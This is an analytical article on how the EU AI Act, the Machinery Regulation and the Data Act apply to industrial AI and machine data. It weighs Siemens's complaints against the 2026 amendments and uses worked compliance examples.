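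A carmaker can probably negotiate for access to machine data, as Siemens argued. A small dairy buying one machine has less to offer, and may not know which readings it will need until something breaks five years later, when the machine is already installed and the dairy can't threaten to buy another brand. A legal right to the data matters most to customers like this, and adds relatively little to what the carmaker could have negotiated anyway.

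In *Improvements needed on the Data Acquis-related parts of the Digital Omnibus*, the digital-rights network EDRi argued for keeping data-access rights strong. It warned that manufacturers could become gatekeepers for the data their products generate, and it was concerned about after-sale businesses such as repair, insurance and energy management. An independent mechanic who cannot see a machine's vibration readings may be unable to diagnose a worn bearing, so the plant has to go back to the manufacturer and accept its price.

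For this reason EDRi disliked the Commission's proposal to let manufacturers also refuse access when a secret might leak abroad. It expected manufacturers to cite this risk by default against smaller competitors that depend on overseas software, owners or investors, even when no secret was realistically in danger. A small firm would find it hard to challenge the refusal. Siemens and BDI had found the same proposal too weak.

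EDRi accepted that protecting trade secrets is legitimate, but wanted manufacturers citing foreign risk to first offer secure access that allows legitimate use without disclosing the secret. A mechanic could, for example, run a diagnosis on the manufacturer's server without copying the readings. Siemens's amendment also leaves room for agreed safeguards. If the two sides cannot agree, however, Siemens would let the manufacturer keep the secret, while EDRi would let the customer contest the refusal and get a quick review from an independent authority.

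Customers may also value the contract requirement for AI training because it gives them bargaining power. The 40 compressor owners who might hold out could ask for a discount, a share in the resulting software or a promise that the model will not help a competitor. Siemens's amendment would remove that bargaining power, though it would also let the manufacturer build a better model, which might benefit the same customers.

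EDRi and Siemens also disagreed about software contracts. Customers may want to leave a supplier because of its prices, a security problem or dependence on a foreign country. EDRi wanted exemptions from the switching rules to be narrow and temporary, because it thought wide ones would let large providers label standard products as "customised" and keep customers locked in. The Commission's proposal would allow proportionate penalties for leaving some fixed-term contracts early. These could cover part of what a supplier had spent on adapting its software without preventing the customer from leaving.

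EDRi based its argument about refusals on incentives and gave no count of how often manufacturers had turned customers away. It also observed that companies mostly share data outside the channels created by an earlier EU law, the Data Governance Act. This is compatible with Siemens's claim that businesses share data voluntarily, but it does not show how many small customers asked for data and got none.

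### Postpone and clarify

The Commission and most member states took a position between these camps in spring 2026. They agreed that companies needed more time and that some requirements overlapped, but they did not share Parliament's view that existing product law covered AI well enough.

According to the draft text that governments commented on in February (reproduced in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text*, 2026), the burden was unexpectedly heavy because standards were late and national authorities and assessment systems were slow to be set up. If so, the sensible remedy is postponement. Denmark, more cautious than in 2025, wrote that a targeted extension of deadlines should remain the main objective, and asked for guidance at least six months before the high-risk rules applied. Ireland wanted fixed dates so that companies could plan.

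Parliament and the Council agreed early to replace the Commission's flexible timetable with fixed dates. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), these are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

They disagreed about the structure of the law. On 23 April, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that member states had rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation*, described a less rigid position the same day. He wrote that countries largely opposed moving AI requirements into sectoral laws but were flexible about which systems should count as high-risk. Officials also discussed limiting the AI Act's requirements where a product law gave equivalent protection, and publishing guidance on combining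 the two procedures.

This would have met part of Siemens's complaint. A robot maker could have avoided a duplicated requirement without losing the rest of the AI Act's framework. But somebody would first have had to compare the laws requirement by requirement, and until then the manufacturer would have had to follow both. ZVEI and VDMA had asked for more.

The Commission wanted this comparison to continue as product laws changed. In a statement published in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), it supported reducing duplication but was "deeply concerned" about two deadlines in the final agreement. The first required it to specify, by 2 August 2027, which AI Act requirements could be limited because product law already gave equal or better protection. The Commission feared that this would turn a continuing task into a one-off and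 leave it less able to deal with later overlaps. The second required it to publish, by 1 August 2027, guidelines on how the two sets of rules fit together. That was a year before the duties for products were due to apply, and the Commission doubted it had enough time to make the guidelines reliable for companies and authorities.

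## Does the AI Act regulate factory AI like consumer AI?

Busch's claim that the EU regulates industrial AI like consumer applications is mostly wrong. The AI Act classifies systems by the harm they could do, and much factory AI was never in the high-risk class. That probably includes the agent Siemens launched on the day of the interview. Busch's complaint about extra layers of oversight had more merit, but it applied to a fairly small group of systems, mainly those that use machine learning to protect people from machines.

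### How a system becomes high-risk

An AI system can become high-risk either through the product it belongs to or through the job it does.

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also need a conformity assessment by an outside body.

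The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, explains these conditions most fully. The draft used the definition of a safety component that was in force when Busch spoke, under which a component can qualify because of its purpose or because its failure would be dangerous. The Commission gave the example of a home gas appliance with AI that improves combustion. The AI is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. AI that only learns when a household wants its heating on is not a safety component, because a fault would mean a cold room or a bigger bill.

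The same test therefore applies to consumer and professional products, and the Commission wrote that either kind could be high-risk. It expected most AI in smart home appliances, such as washing machines and televisions, to fall outside that category. Busch was right that the EU had put household goods and factory equipment under one law, but the test is based on danger, so a robot arm is much more likely to be classed as high-risk than a washing machine.

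The condition about outside assessment narrows the high-risk class further for machines. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), lists riskier equipment in two parts. Makers of products in the six categories in Part A must use a notified body. Makers of products in the 19 categories in Part B, which include circular saws and hand-loaded metal presses, can certify their own products if they follow harmonised standards covering every relevant safety requirement. Makers of all other machines can certify their own products whether or not they follow those standards.

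The European Commission interpreted the AI Act's condition as covering both lists, even where a manufacturer of Part B equipment certifies its own product. AI in a machine on neither list would become high-risk by this route only if the AI system itself was listed. This can happen because Part A includes safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour", as well as systems of this kind built into a machine.

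Article 6(2) also classes a system as high-risk if it is intended for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The two that matter most to industry are safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of electricity, gas or water, and employment, including recruitment, promotion, dismissal and some ways of allocating work. A provider can avoid the high-risk rules under certain conditions if its system poses no significant risk, but it must document that judgement before sale and register the system in an EU database.

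### The duties, and what machinery law already covers

The duties for a high-risk system include risk management, documentation, human oversight, quality management and monitoring after sale. The provider must also check that the training and test data are suitable, and the system must keep logs and be accurate, robust and secure against attack. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, lists deaths, serious damage to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure among the serious incidents that a provider must report. The Act does not regulate research, development or testing before a system goes on sale, except for testing in real-world conditions.

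The Machinery Regulation will overlap with much of the AI Act when it starts to apply on 20 January 2027. TÜV AI.Lab pointed to its rules on limits, records and correction for machines with self-evolving behaviour. Data about safety-related decisions must be kept for a year. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the machine's settings in a way that could create danger, even while it is learning. Where relevant, the machine should also communicate to operators what it is about to do and why.

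Some European Union requirements apply to all machines, whether or not they learn. For example, control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attacks, a requirement that overlaps with the AI Act. A log of new safety software versions must also remain available for five years.

Machinery law requires anyone who sells a self-evolving safety function to use a notified body, whatever standards exist. The AI Act is less strict here because it leaves the choice of procedure to the product law. So the shortage of assessors that ZVEI complained about would remain a problem for these systems even without the AI Act.

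Busch's complaint about extra layers was therefore fair for AI with a safety function in machinery. Both laws would have required a manufacturer to assess risks, keep logs and protect the system against attacks. But the original Act let manufacturers combine the two assessments, so the laws duplicated requirements more than procedures.

### Five systems under both versions

The July 2026 amendment gave only one of five typical industrial systems, the safety camera, a different set of duties. It postponed the duties for AI in power grids and shift planning but kept them in the AI Act.

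| System | Law in April 2026 | Law since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance to avoid downtime | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| Camera that stops a robot when a person approaches | Usually high-risk, with AI Act duties from August 2027 | Usually high-risk, with duties to come through the Machinery Regulation by August 2028 |
| Agent that writes controller code for an engineer to review | Probably not high-risk | Probably not high-risk |
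| AI that controls a power grid | High-risk if it is a safety component, with duties from August 2026 | Same, with duties from December 2027 |
| AI that assigns shifts | High-risk if it judges workers' behaviour or traits, or decides terms of work, with duties from August 2026 | Same, with duties from December 2027 |

A compressor maker might train a predictive maintenance model to estimate when a bearing will wear out. If a missed warning only means that the compressor stops, the model is not a safety component. A model that monitors a part whose failure could hurt someone, such as a pressure relief valve, may be one, because the European Commission counted detecting wear in safety-related parts as a safety function. Pressure equipment is still in Section A, so such a model could remain directly under the AI Act if the equipment needs outside assessment.

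The European Commission was more lenient about infrastructure. In *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples, it classified a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines as not high-risk, because the pipeline's separate safety systems would keep working.

The Commission's draft used a system almost exactly like the camera as an example of a safety component. That system detects a person in a robot cell and slows or stops the robot. Whether the camera also met the condition about outside assessment depended on how its maker sold it. As a separate product, it would be on one of the Machinery Regulation's lists, either as a self-evolving safety component or as a device for detecting people. If a robot maker built it into its own robot, the answer would probably depend on whether the camera counted as self-evolving.

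Experts disagree about what that term means. TÜV AI.Lab thought it excluded AI that had finished learning before sale. Another testing company, Intertek (2025), argued that a trained model had evolved during training and would still behave unpredictably afterwards, so most machine-learning components must meet the stricter rules. Legislators did not clarify the term in July. The disagreement may not matter for a hand-loaded metal press, because most such presses are on the list themselves.

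Siemens's Eigen Engineering Agent, which writes control code, is harder to classify because the Commission's draft contains no example of this kind of AI. It seems to fall outside the high-risk class because an engineer uses it as a tool and reviews its work, so it does not become a component of the finished machine. Faulty code could injure someone, but machinery law makes the manufacturer responsible for a safe control system whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

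An agent that rewrote a running machine's safety logic without review would be different, because it would in effect be part of the control system. Legislators have not exempted agents as a category. In July they added an annex that sorts AI systems by type so that each notified body can state which types it is competent to assess. One of the annex's categories includes "Agentic AI".

AI used in the power grid is high-risk only if it is a safety component, a condition that the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* called a "narrow gateway". In the European Commission's examples, AI that looks for anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown, but not if it finds anomalies for an operator to check. AI that forecasts demand or warns a control centre of an impending outage is not high-risk either. The Commission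 also excluded a system that forecasts grid imbalances because it saw no direct link to harm, although it accepted that errors could affect the grid's stability.

A system that switched loads by itself would be a stronger candidate for a safety component, since the Commission excluded the outage warning partly because a person still had to act on it. Siemens could reasonably complain about uncertainty here. The Commission used the same fact in opposite ways. It counted a system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges as a safety component partly because operators could manage the bridges without it, but excluded a traffic analysis tool partly because traffic systems could function without it.

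The AI Act's rules on shift planning have little to do with machine safety. Annex III includes AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) noted. *Recital 57* of the Act explains that such systems could affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights as workers. Software that gives the best shifts to the workers it rates as most reliable would be high-risk, but software that assigns shifts only by availability and required certificates might not be, unless it affected terms of employment, such as who earns extra pay for working nights.

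The AI Act treats a factory like any other workplace when software allocates work. I think that is reasonable, because a welder and a delivery driver have much the same interest in how software allocates their work.

### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI omnibus, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. A safety camera for a robot can still count as high-risk, but the Act's duties no longer apply to it directly. The parts of the Act that still apply to such systems are mainly the classification rule and a new option for member states to allow tests in real-world conditions.

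The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. It will do so through a delegated act, a detailed measure it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council, either of which can block it. The requirements must reflect both the AI Act's requirements for the system itself and the duties on quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting that Denmark, Slovenia and Spain had feared would cease to apply. The Commission can adapt them to machines but must keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

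Machine makers therefore benefit more from having a single set of rules than from any loosening of them. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by the French occupational safety body EUROGIP, a manufacturer should in principle no longer need two separate assessments, one of the AI component under the AI Act and one of the whole machine under machinery law.

Legislators also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", though less than it first appears. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks, but the Commission had already interpreted the old definition in almost the same words in May. A new paragraph excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, and the next paragraph reverses that exclusion for any system whose failure would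 endanger health and safety.

But that paragraph does not mention property, so an AI system that could ruin a furnace but not hurt anyone may now fall outside the definition. Siemens also has a better argument that its code-writing agent is not high-risk, because user assistance and automation are excluded. Legislators did not adopt VDMA's idea of excluding parts that a machine needs to run.

The deadlines also moved. When Busch spoke in April, the duties for Annex III uses were due on 2 August 2026, little more than three months later. Those duties now apply from December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and the duties for AI in products from August 2028, a delay of 12 months, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

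Manufacturers may get longer than that for existing designs. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties unless it significantly changes the design. This could help industrial suppliers that sell the same model for years, but it is less useful for AI products that change often.

VDMA had warned that a halfway solution might be worse than the original text. The final law gave it the minimum it had asked for on machinery, but some of the problems it feared remain. A machine maker still has to check the AI Act to find out whether a system is high-risk, and then the Machinery Regulation to find out what the maker must do about it. The European Union set a date by which the new machinery requirements must apply but no earlier deadline for the Commission to publish them, so manufacturers could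 have little time to prepare. They were also still waiting for the Commission's final guidelines on classification, which it planned to adopt by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article from the compliance software company Secure Privacy.

### What still applies to Siemens

The July law affects Siemens's businesses very differently. The company also makes trains, which were in Section B from the start, so the AI Act's product duties never applied directly to onboard AI that enforces speed limits or prevents collisions. Busch's complaint about double regulation under the AI Act therefore had little to do with trains, one of the company's largest products.

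Medical devices stayed in Section A, so a scanner or diagnostic program with high-risk AI will have to meet both medical device law and the AI Act. This affects Siemens Healthineers, the medical technology company that Siemens floated in 2018. The Commission may still limit AI Act duties that overlap with medical device law.

Lifts, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres also stayed in Section A. This affects Siemens when its AI serves as a safety component in such products, for example when it monitors gas concentrations in a chemical plant and triggers a shutdown. A mobile robot for the same plant could fall under both machinery law and the law on explosive atmospheres, and might still have to comply with the AI Act directly.

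Section A also lists radio equipment, but this probably has little effect on industrial devices with wireless connections. Under the amendment, an outside assessment does not count if a product needs it only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference. Manufacturers can already certify the safety of their own radio equipment without following harmonised standards.

The rules for grids changed only in their later date and revised definition. Some of Siemens's building technology could also fall under the rules for critical infrastructure. The European Commission listed an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, and fire safety is part of Siemens's buildings business.

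### What compliance might cost

Published estimates of the cost of compliance differ widely. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, put a small firm's first-year cost at up to €600,000. ZVEI cited a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400, the top of which is about one-fifteenth of DIGITALEUROPE's maximum. Both estimates are forecasts, because the high-risk duties have not yet applied to anyone.

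The figures depend heavily on which procedures a company already has. A first-year maximum would include work that the company would not have to repeat for its next product, such as setting up a quality management system. The Commission's range would hardly pay for one engineer for a year, so it seems plausible only for a company with most of the procedures in place. An established press manufacturer already assesses risks and keeps technical files, and it may work with a notified body, so its extra costs would come mainly from checking training data and monitoring the AI after sale. A start-up selling its first safety camera would have to set up all of these procedures, and DIGITALEUROPE's figure may be closer to its costs.

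The number of units sold matters as much as the total cost. If a specialised manufacturer sells 30 machines, €40,400 adds about €1,350 to the cost of each, which a buyer of industrial equipment might hardly notice. €600,000 adds €20,000 per machine, enough to make some manufacturers leave the AI out. ZVEI's argument about small production runs is therefore convincing at the upper estimate but much weaker at the lower one.

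Neither sum is large for Siemens. Even if each of the 38 AI offerings Busch counted in November 2025 cost €600,000, the total would be €22.8 million, or about 2 percent of the €1 billion programme. A large company's costs per product could be higher than a small firm's, but many of the 38 are unlikely to be high-risk. The calculation leaves out delay, which could cost Siemens more than the paperwork if a product had to wait months for a notified body's assessment.

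## Does the Data Act treat machine data like personal data?

EU law does not treat machine data the same way as personal data, though Busch complained that doing so was "complete nonsense". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to data about identifiable people, and the Data Act has separate rules for non-personal product data. Two months later Siemens made a different complaint, that the Data Act treats product data "even stricter than personal data". This is too sweeping, but it is correct on one point that matters a great deal for AI. A manufacturer needs a contract with the customer before it can use non-personal data from the customer's machine, whereas a company can sometimes use personal data without asking the person first.

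### Personal data in machine readings

The Data Act and the GDPR can both apply to data from one machine. A lathe might record its spindle speed and the login of the employee operating it. The spindle speed alone is not personal data, but together with the login it shows how fast a particular employee worked. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft amendment dated 29 May, restates that the GDPR applies whenever companies handle personal data under the Data Act.

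The manufacturer could delete the logins or replace them with codes (pseudonymisation). Codes are the weaker solution, because anyone with the key can still identify the employee. The Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data so that pseudonymised data would fall outside the GDPR (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, on the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org). In October the member states decided to keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Business groups had already called the loss of the new definition a "significant setback" in a June paper published by the Czech industry confederation SPCR (2026). Siemens's complaint about having to separate personal from non-personal data therefore still holds for machines that record who is operating them.

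Busch can also be read more generously. Siemens wrote that the Data Act follows a "regulatory logic borrowed largely from consumer/personal data frameworks", and the Act does resemble the GDPR, which lets people obtain a copy of their data and sometimes move it to another company. The Data Act gives a similar right to whoever uses a connected product, even a carmaker with 100,000 employees. But this part of the Act mostly settles a commercial question between the company that built a machine and the company that runs it, whereas the GDPR protects people.

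### Who controls the readings

Article 3 of the Data Act requires manufacturers to design connected products so that users can access the data easily, securely and free of charge, and directly from the product where relevant and technically feasible. This duty covers products that reach the market after 12 September 2026, so it did not yet apply when Busch gave his interview.

If users cannot get the data directly, Article 4 requires the data holder to supply whatever it can obtain without disproportionate effort. Users must receive data of the same quality as the manufacturer's, along with the information needed to interpret it. Where feasible, they must receive it continuously and in real time.

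Article 5 lets a user have the manufacturer send data to someone else at no charge to the user. The manufacturer can generally charge a business recipient reasonable compensation. The largest online platforms, which the EU has designated as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act, cannot receive data this way.

Neither the user of a connected product nor a third party who receives its data may use the data to develop a competing connected product. They may, however, use it to develop a competing service. A software firm could use a lathe's readings to sell fault detection in competition with the lathe's maker, but not to design a rival lathe. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* therefore goes too far when it describes the user as free to share the data with any third party for any purpose.

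If a recipient breaks this ban, the manufacturer can demand that it delete the data and stop selling the resulting product. But the manufacturer would first have to discover the breach, and a rival's engineers can learn from readings without copying anything into a design file. The ban also does not protect manufacturers that earn much of their money from software and maintenance, as Siemens increasingly wants to.

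According to recital 15, the Data Act does not cover information that a manufacturer infers from the readings with its own complex software. A customer can demand the vibration readings, but not the trained model or its prediction that a bearing will fail in three weeks. This partly answers Siemens's question about why anyone would invest in industrial AI if competitors could obtain the data. Competitors cannot demand the AI, though they can obtain some of the raw data if the users agree.

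Article 4(13) contains the contract requirement. It also forbids the data holder from using non-personal product data to learn about the user's finances or production methods in ways that could damage the user's market position. For example, a lathe maker could not study one customer's running hours to help another customer underbid that customer. Under Article 4(14), the data holder may pass non-personal product data to third parties only to fulfil its contract with the user.

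These duties also cover trade secrets. HLC's *EU Digital Omnibus and Data Act* describes three steps. First, the manufacturer should normally share the data under agreed safeguards, such as a confidentiality agreement or restricted access. Second, it may withhold the data or suspend sharing if the other side rejects the safeguards or fails to apply them. Third, it may refuse outright under Article 4(8) for users and Article 5(11) for third parties, but only on the strict conditions that Siemens found practically impossible to meet. A refusal can cover only the specific data that pose the danger. In Germany the manufacturer must report it to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which became responsible for enforcing the Data Act on 30 May 2026, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026).

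### Contracts and legitimate interest

Consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data under the GDPR. Another is "legitimate interest", which a company can try to rely on when it wants to train an AI model. The company must have a real and lawful purpose, need the data to achieve it, and show that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. It has to inform them, and they can object, but it does not have to ask them beforehand. Many AI providers already rely on this basis, although lawyers dispute how much it permits, according to the German AI news site KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

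A manufacturer has no such option for non-personal product data. If a customer's contract does not mention AI training, the manufacturer cannot train on the readings by arguing that its interest in a better model outweighs the customer's interest in keeping them to itself. Siemens is right to call the Data Act stricter here, because the GDPR can allow a company to use personal data when the individual has said nothing. The Data Act is also stricter about passing data on, since a company can sometimes share personal data on the basis of legitimate interest.

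In most other respects the GDPR is far more demanding. A company that holds personal data must limit what it collects, delete data it no longer needs, answer requests from individuals and protect data it sends abroad. The maximum fine is 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, which for Siemens would be about €3.2 billion. Few comparable duties apply to machine data, such as the temperature of a bearing, once a customer has signed a suitable clause. A machine maker would also struggle to rely on legitimate interest, because it would have to show that it needs to know who was operating a lathe to detect a worn part.

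The member states' October position would nevertheless widen the difference that Siemens complains about. It adds an article to the GDPR confirming that companies may use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent, as KIberblick explained. People would keep their right to object, according to Rudl. The member states' June draft left the contract requirement for non-personal product data unchanged. If both rules became law, the EU would expressly allow companies to train AI on personal data without consent but still require a contract for machine data, so manufacturers training AI would be better off if the EU treated machine data like personal data.

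One defense of the difference is that the customer's permission has commercial value, and the customer may want to sell or withhold it. But this concerns bargaining between companies and does not explain why the EU should make vibration readings harder to use than personal data.

### A fault-detection model for 1,000 machine tools

Suppose a manufacturer has sold 1,000 machine tools to 200 customers and wants to train a model to detect faults from vibration and motor current readings. It already receives these readings over the internet. It asks every customer for permission, but 30 of them, who own 250 of the machines, refuse.

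The manufacturer may train the model on non-personal data from the other 750 machines. It may not use the readings from the 250, even though they are already on its servers. If those 30 customers have maintenance contracts, it can still use their readings to maintain their own machines, because they agreed to that. It can also run machines in its own test hall, where it is the user, and deliberately damage parts to collect examples of faults. For readings linked to an operator's login, the customer's signature is not enough, and the manufacturer must either have a legal basis under the GDPR or remove the link.

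How much the refusals matter depends on who refuses. If a certain fault affects two machines in every hundred each year, the manufacturer would expect 15 examples a year instead of 20, which would make training the model harder but probably not prevent it. If the 30 customers who refuse are the aerospace suppliers that cut titanium, the manufacturer may have almost no examples of the faults that titanium causes, and the model could be unreliable for those customers.

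The manufacturer must give all 200 customers access to the readings from their own machines, including the 30 who refused to let it use their readings. No customer can demand another customer's readings. If 60 customers ask the manufacturer to send their data to a start-up that sells fault detection for several brands of machine, it must do so, subject to the rules on trade secrets, and can charge the start-up reasonable compensation. The start-up may train a competing model on the data if the customers agree. It could eventually have data from more brands than any single manufacturer has, which is one of the results legislators wanted.

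Siemens could be in the start-up's position. A factory that uses Siemens software could ask the makers of its other machines to send the machines' readings to Siemens, which wants such data for its own industrial AI model. Siemens is asking legislators to end this right between businesses, which would remove a way for it to obtain data as well as a duty to supply them. It evidently expects to gain more from voluntary agreements such as its alliance with German machine builders. But those agreements also need customers' permission if the members want to exchange non-personal readings from machines they have sold.

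A rival machine-tool maker might also receive readings, perhaps because it services every machine in a customer's plant. It could use them for repairs but not to develop a competing machine tool. If very detailed readings of motor current would reveal how the manufacturer's controller suppresses vibration, the manufacturer could insist on safeguards, such as letting the rival analyse the readings only on the manufacturer's server. If the manufacturer could show that serious damage was highly likely despite the safeguards, it could refuse to provide those readings, but it would still have to share the hourly temperatures.

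A standard contract clause would solve much of the problem. Siemens wrote that European companies "must individually negotiate data-use clauses", but the Act requires only a contract, so a manufacturer can put the same clause into all its terms of sale. The clause would let the manufacturer use non-personal readings to develop, train and test fault-detection models, and send those readings to named partners for that purpose. Most small customers would probably sign it with the other terms. The Act also requires the Commission to recommend optional model contract terms.

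The clause has limits. Under Article 13 of the Act, a data term that one company imposes on another does not bind the weaker company if it is unfair, for example because it allows uses that seriously harm that company's legitimate interests. Large customers can still insist on removing the clause. It also does not automatically cover machines already in use, which may run for decades, change owners or be sold through dealers who hold the only contract with the user. If updating each of the 200 contracts took a lawyer ten hours, the work would take 2,000 hours, or somewhat more than a year for one person. That would be a real expense for a medium-sized manufacturer, but it would be mostly a one-time expense and hardly a reason to abandon the model.

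No drafting can fix the 30 refusals, so the manufacturer would have to buy those customers' permission or do without their data.

### What the data omnibus would change

The Commission's November 2025 proposal left the contract requirement unchanged. For manufacturers, it mainly added the second ground for refusing to disclose trade secrets, the risk of a leak abroad.

Member states then argued about whether this was enough. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679* (2026), a note dated 1 June, they had reached a "delicate balance" in 2023 between protecting trade secrets and supplying enough good data for AI, research and innovation. Some governments now wanted companies to have more room to refuse, and not to have to report every refusal. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* named Germany,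 Portugal, Italy, Austria, Spain and France as supporting stronger protection. Austria, Portugal and Spain were therefore on German industry's side over trade secrets, although in April they had opposed it over moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements.

The Council of the EU's draft of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), went further than the Commission by dropping the condition that a refusal requires exceptional circumstances. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that it also lowered the standard of proof for economic damage from "highly likely" to "likely". When assessing foreign risks, a manufacturer could consider weak enforcement or past infringements without analysing another country's whole legal system, but it could not simply refuse every company from that country. In comments circulated by the Council, the Czech government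 objected that the draft made the exemptions "widely applicable" and undermined the Data Act's main principles. The Netherlands, Belgium, Malta and Greece also preferred the version from May.

Drafts from two European Parliament committees would instead restrict refusals. The legal affairs committee's draft opinion of 5 June would keep refusal "a measure of last resort", available only after the parties had tried proportionate safeguards (European Parliament, 2026). According to Simmons & Simmons, the internal market committee's draft of 8 June would stop manufacturers from relying on "generalised assumptions" about a country or a type of owner, and would make authorities review refusals quickly.

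| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Member states' draft, June 2026 | Two Parliament committees' drafts, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal because of economic damage | Exceptional cases in which damage is highly likely | Cases in which damage is likely | Last resort after safeguards |
| Refusal because a secret may leak abroad | Allowed if the risk is high | Allowed if the risk is high, with guidelines from the Commission | Legal affairs would delete this ground; internal market would require a specific risk that safeguards cannot address |
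| Customised software under contracts from 12 September 2025 or earlier | Exempt from most switching rules | Exempt from most switching rules | No new exemption |

The two lead committees, on industry and civil liberties, did not address trade secrets in their joint draft of 22 June. Simmons & Simmons took this as a sign that the committees were content with the Commission's wording. That is plausible, but they may instead have left the subject to other committees, and members could still propose amendments.

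None of these versions gives Siemens the exclusion of trade secrets it asked for, let alone an exemption for dealings between businesses. The member states' June draft comes closest. In the machine-tool example, the manufacturer could more easily withhold the readings that reveal how the controller works, but would still have to justify each refusal. The business groups' SPCR paper accepts that the draft improves on the Commission's proposal but objects to this remaining need for proof. The internal market committee's version could leave manufacturers slightly worse off than today.

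DIGITALEUROPE also wanted to end mandatory sharing between businesses. In *The Data Act is creating doors that no company is knocking on*, its director general, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), argued for voluntary sharing with codes of conduct for each industry. She also argued that hackers could exploit the technical interfaces companies must build for users who may never ask for the data, a risk Siemens had not emphasised. This is a reasonable concern, although the Act already lets the parties restrict access by contract where it would undermine a product's legally required security and seriously endanger people. Her claim that the rules put 65 million jobs at risk is less convincing. That is roughly the number of jobs in all EU industries that make intensive use of intellectual property, and she did not show that data sharing threatens them. She also gave no figures for how many companies had asked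 for data, although her title makes that the central question.

Austria made the proposal most relevant to AI training. On 8 October its government asked that manufacturers be allowed to use non-personal product data to develop, train and test AI and to improve their products, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026). Manufacturers would have to apply technical and organisational safeguards and respect other parties' trade secrets. The proposal is narrower than the general right of use that Siemens wanted, but depending on the safeguards, it might still let the manufacturer in the example train on data from all 1,000 machines.

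The member states agreed on their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and listed protecting trade secrets among the position's main aims. Austria had rejected the previous compromise partly because it wanted easier use of data for AI, so its vote suggests that the contract requirement survived. Germany reportedly objected to the rules on website cookies, so its vote is not good evidence that it found the position too weak on machine data.

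Siemens would gain less on software contracts. The June draft extended the Commission's proportionate early termination penalties to all fixed-term contracts. But it did not clarify which services count as data processing services, which Greenberg Traurig considered the more fundamental question. It also kept the cut-off date that Siemens wanted to remove. Austria asked for exemptions for customised software, while the two Parliament committees shared EDRi's fear that providers would relabel standard products as customised.

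Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and cannot begin trilogue negotiations with the member states and the Commission until then. EU leaders had called in March 2026 for agreement on all the omnibus proposals by the end of the year. Because of the delay, a ban on charging customers for switching providers will take full effect on 12 January 2027, before Parliament votes. Until the institutions agree on a new text, the manufacturer in the example needs 200 signatures to train on data from all 1,000 machines.

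## Would looser EU rules change where Siemens invests?

Looser rules might lead Siemens to sell some AI products in Europe sooner, and would let it train them on more European data. They would probably have less effect on where Siemens develops those products. The AI Act and the Data Act apply mainly based on where customers are, so a laboratory in Seattle working on a product for a German factory faces nearly the same rules as one in Munich. Siemens also had other reasons to invest in the United States and China, several of which it had named before Busch's threat.

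### What moving research abroad would avoid

The AI Act covers any company that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever that company is based. It also covers companies abroad if people in the EU use what their systems produce, for example when a control centre in Texas runs AI for a European plant.

The AI Act's duties depend on where a company sells an AI system, not where it develops it. For example, AI that switches loads on a power grid by itself could count as high-risk. The duties would apply if Siemens developed it in Seattle and sold it to a grid operator in Bavaria, but not if Siemens developed it in Munich and sold it only to a utility in Ohio. The Machinery Regulation also depends on where a company sells a machine, so moving machinery's AI duties into that law did not change this.

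The AI Act exempts most research, but not tests in real-world conditions. Siemens could therefore avoid the Act by running a trial in an Ohio factory instead of a Bavarian one, where it might apply. But a high-risk AI provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, so a company that left entirely would take on a new duty.

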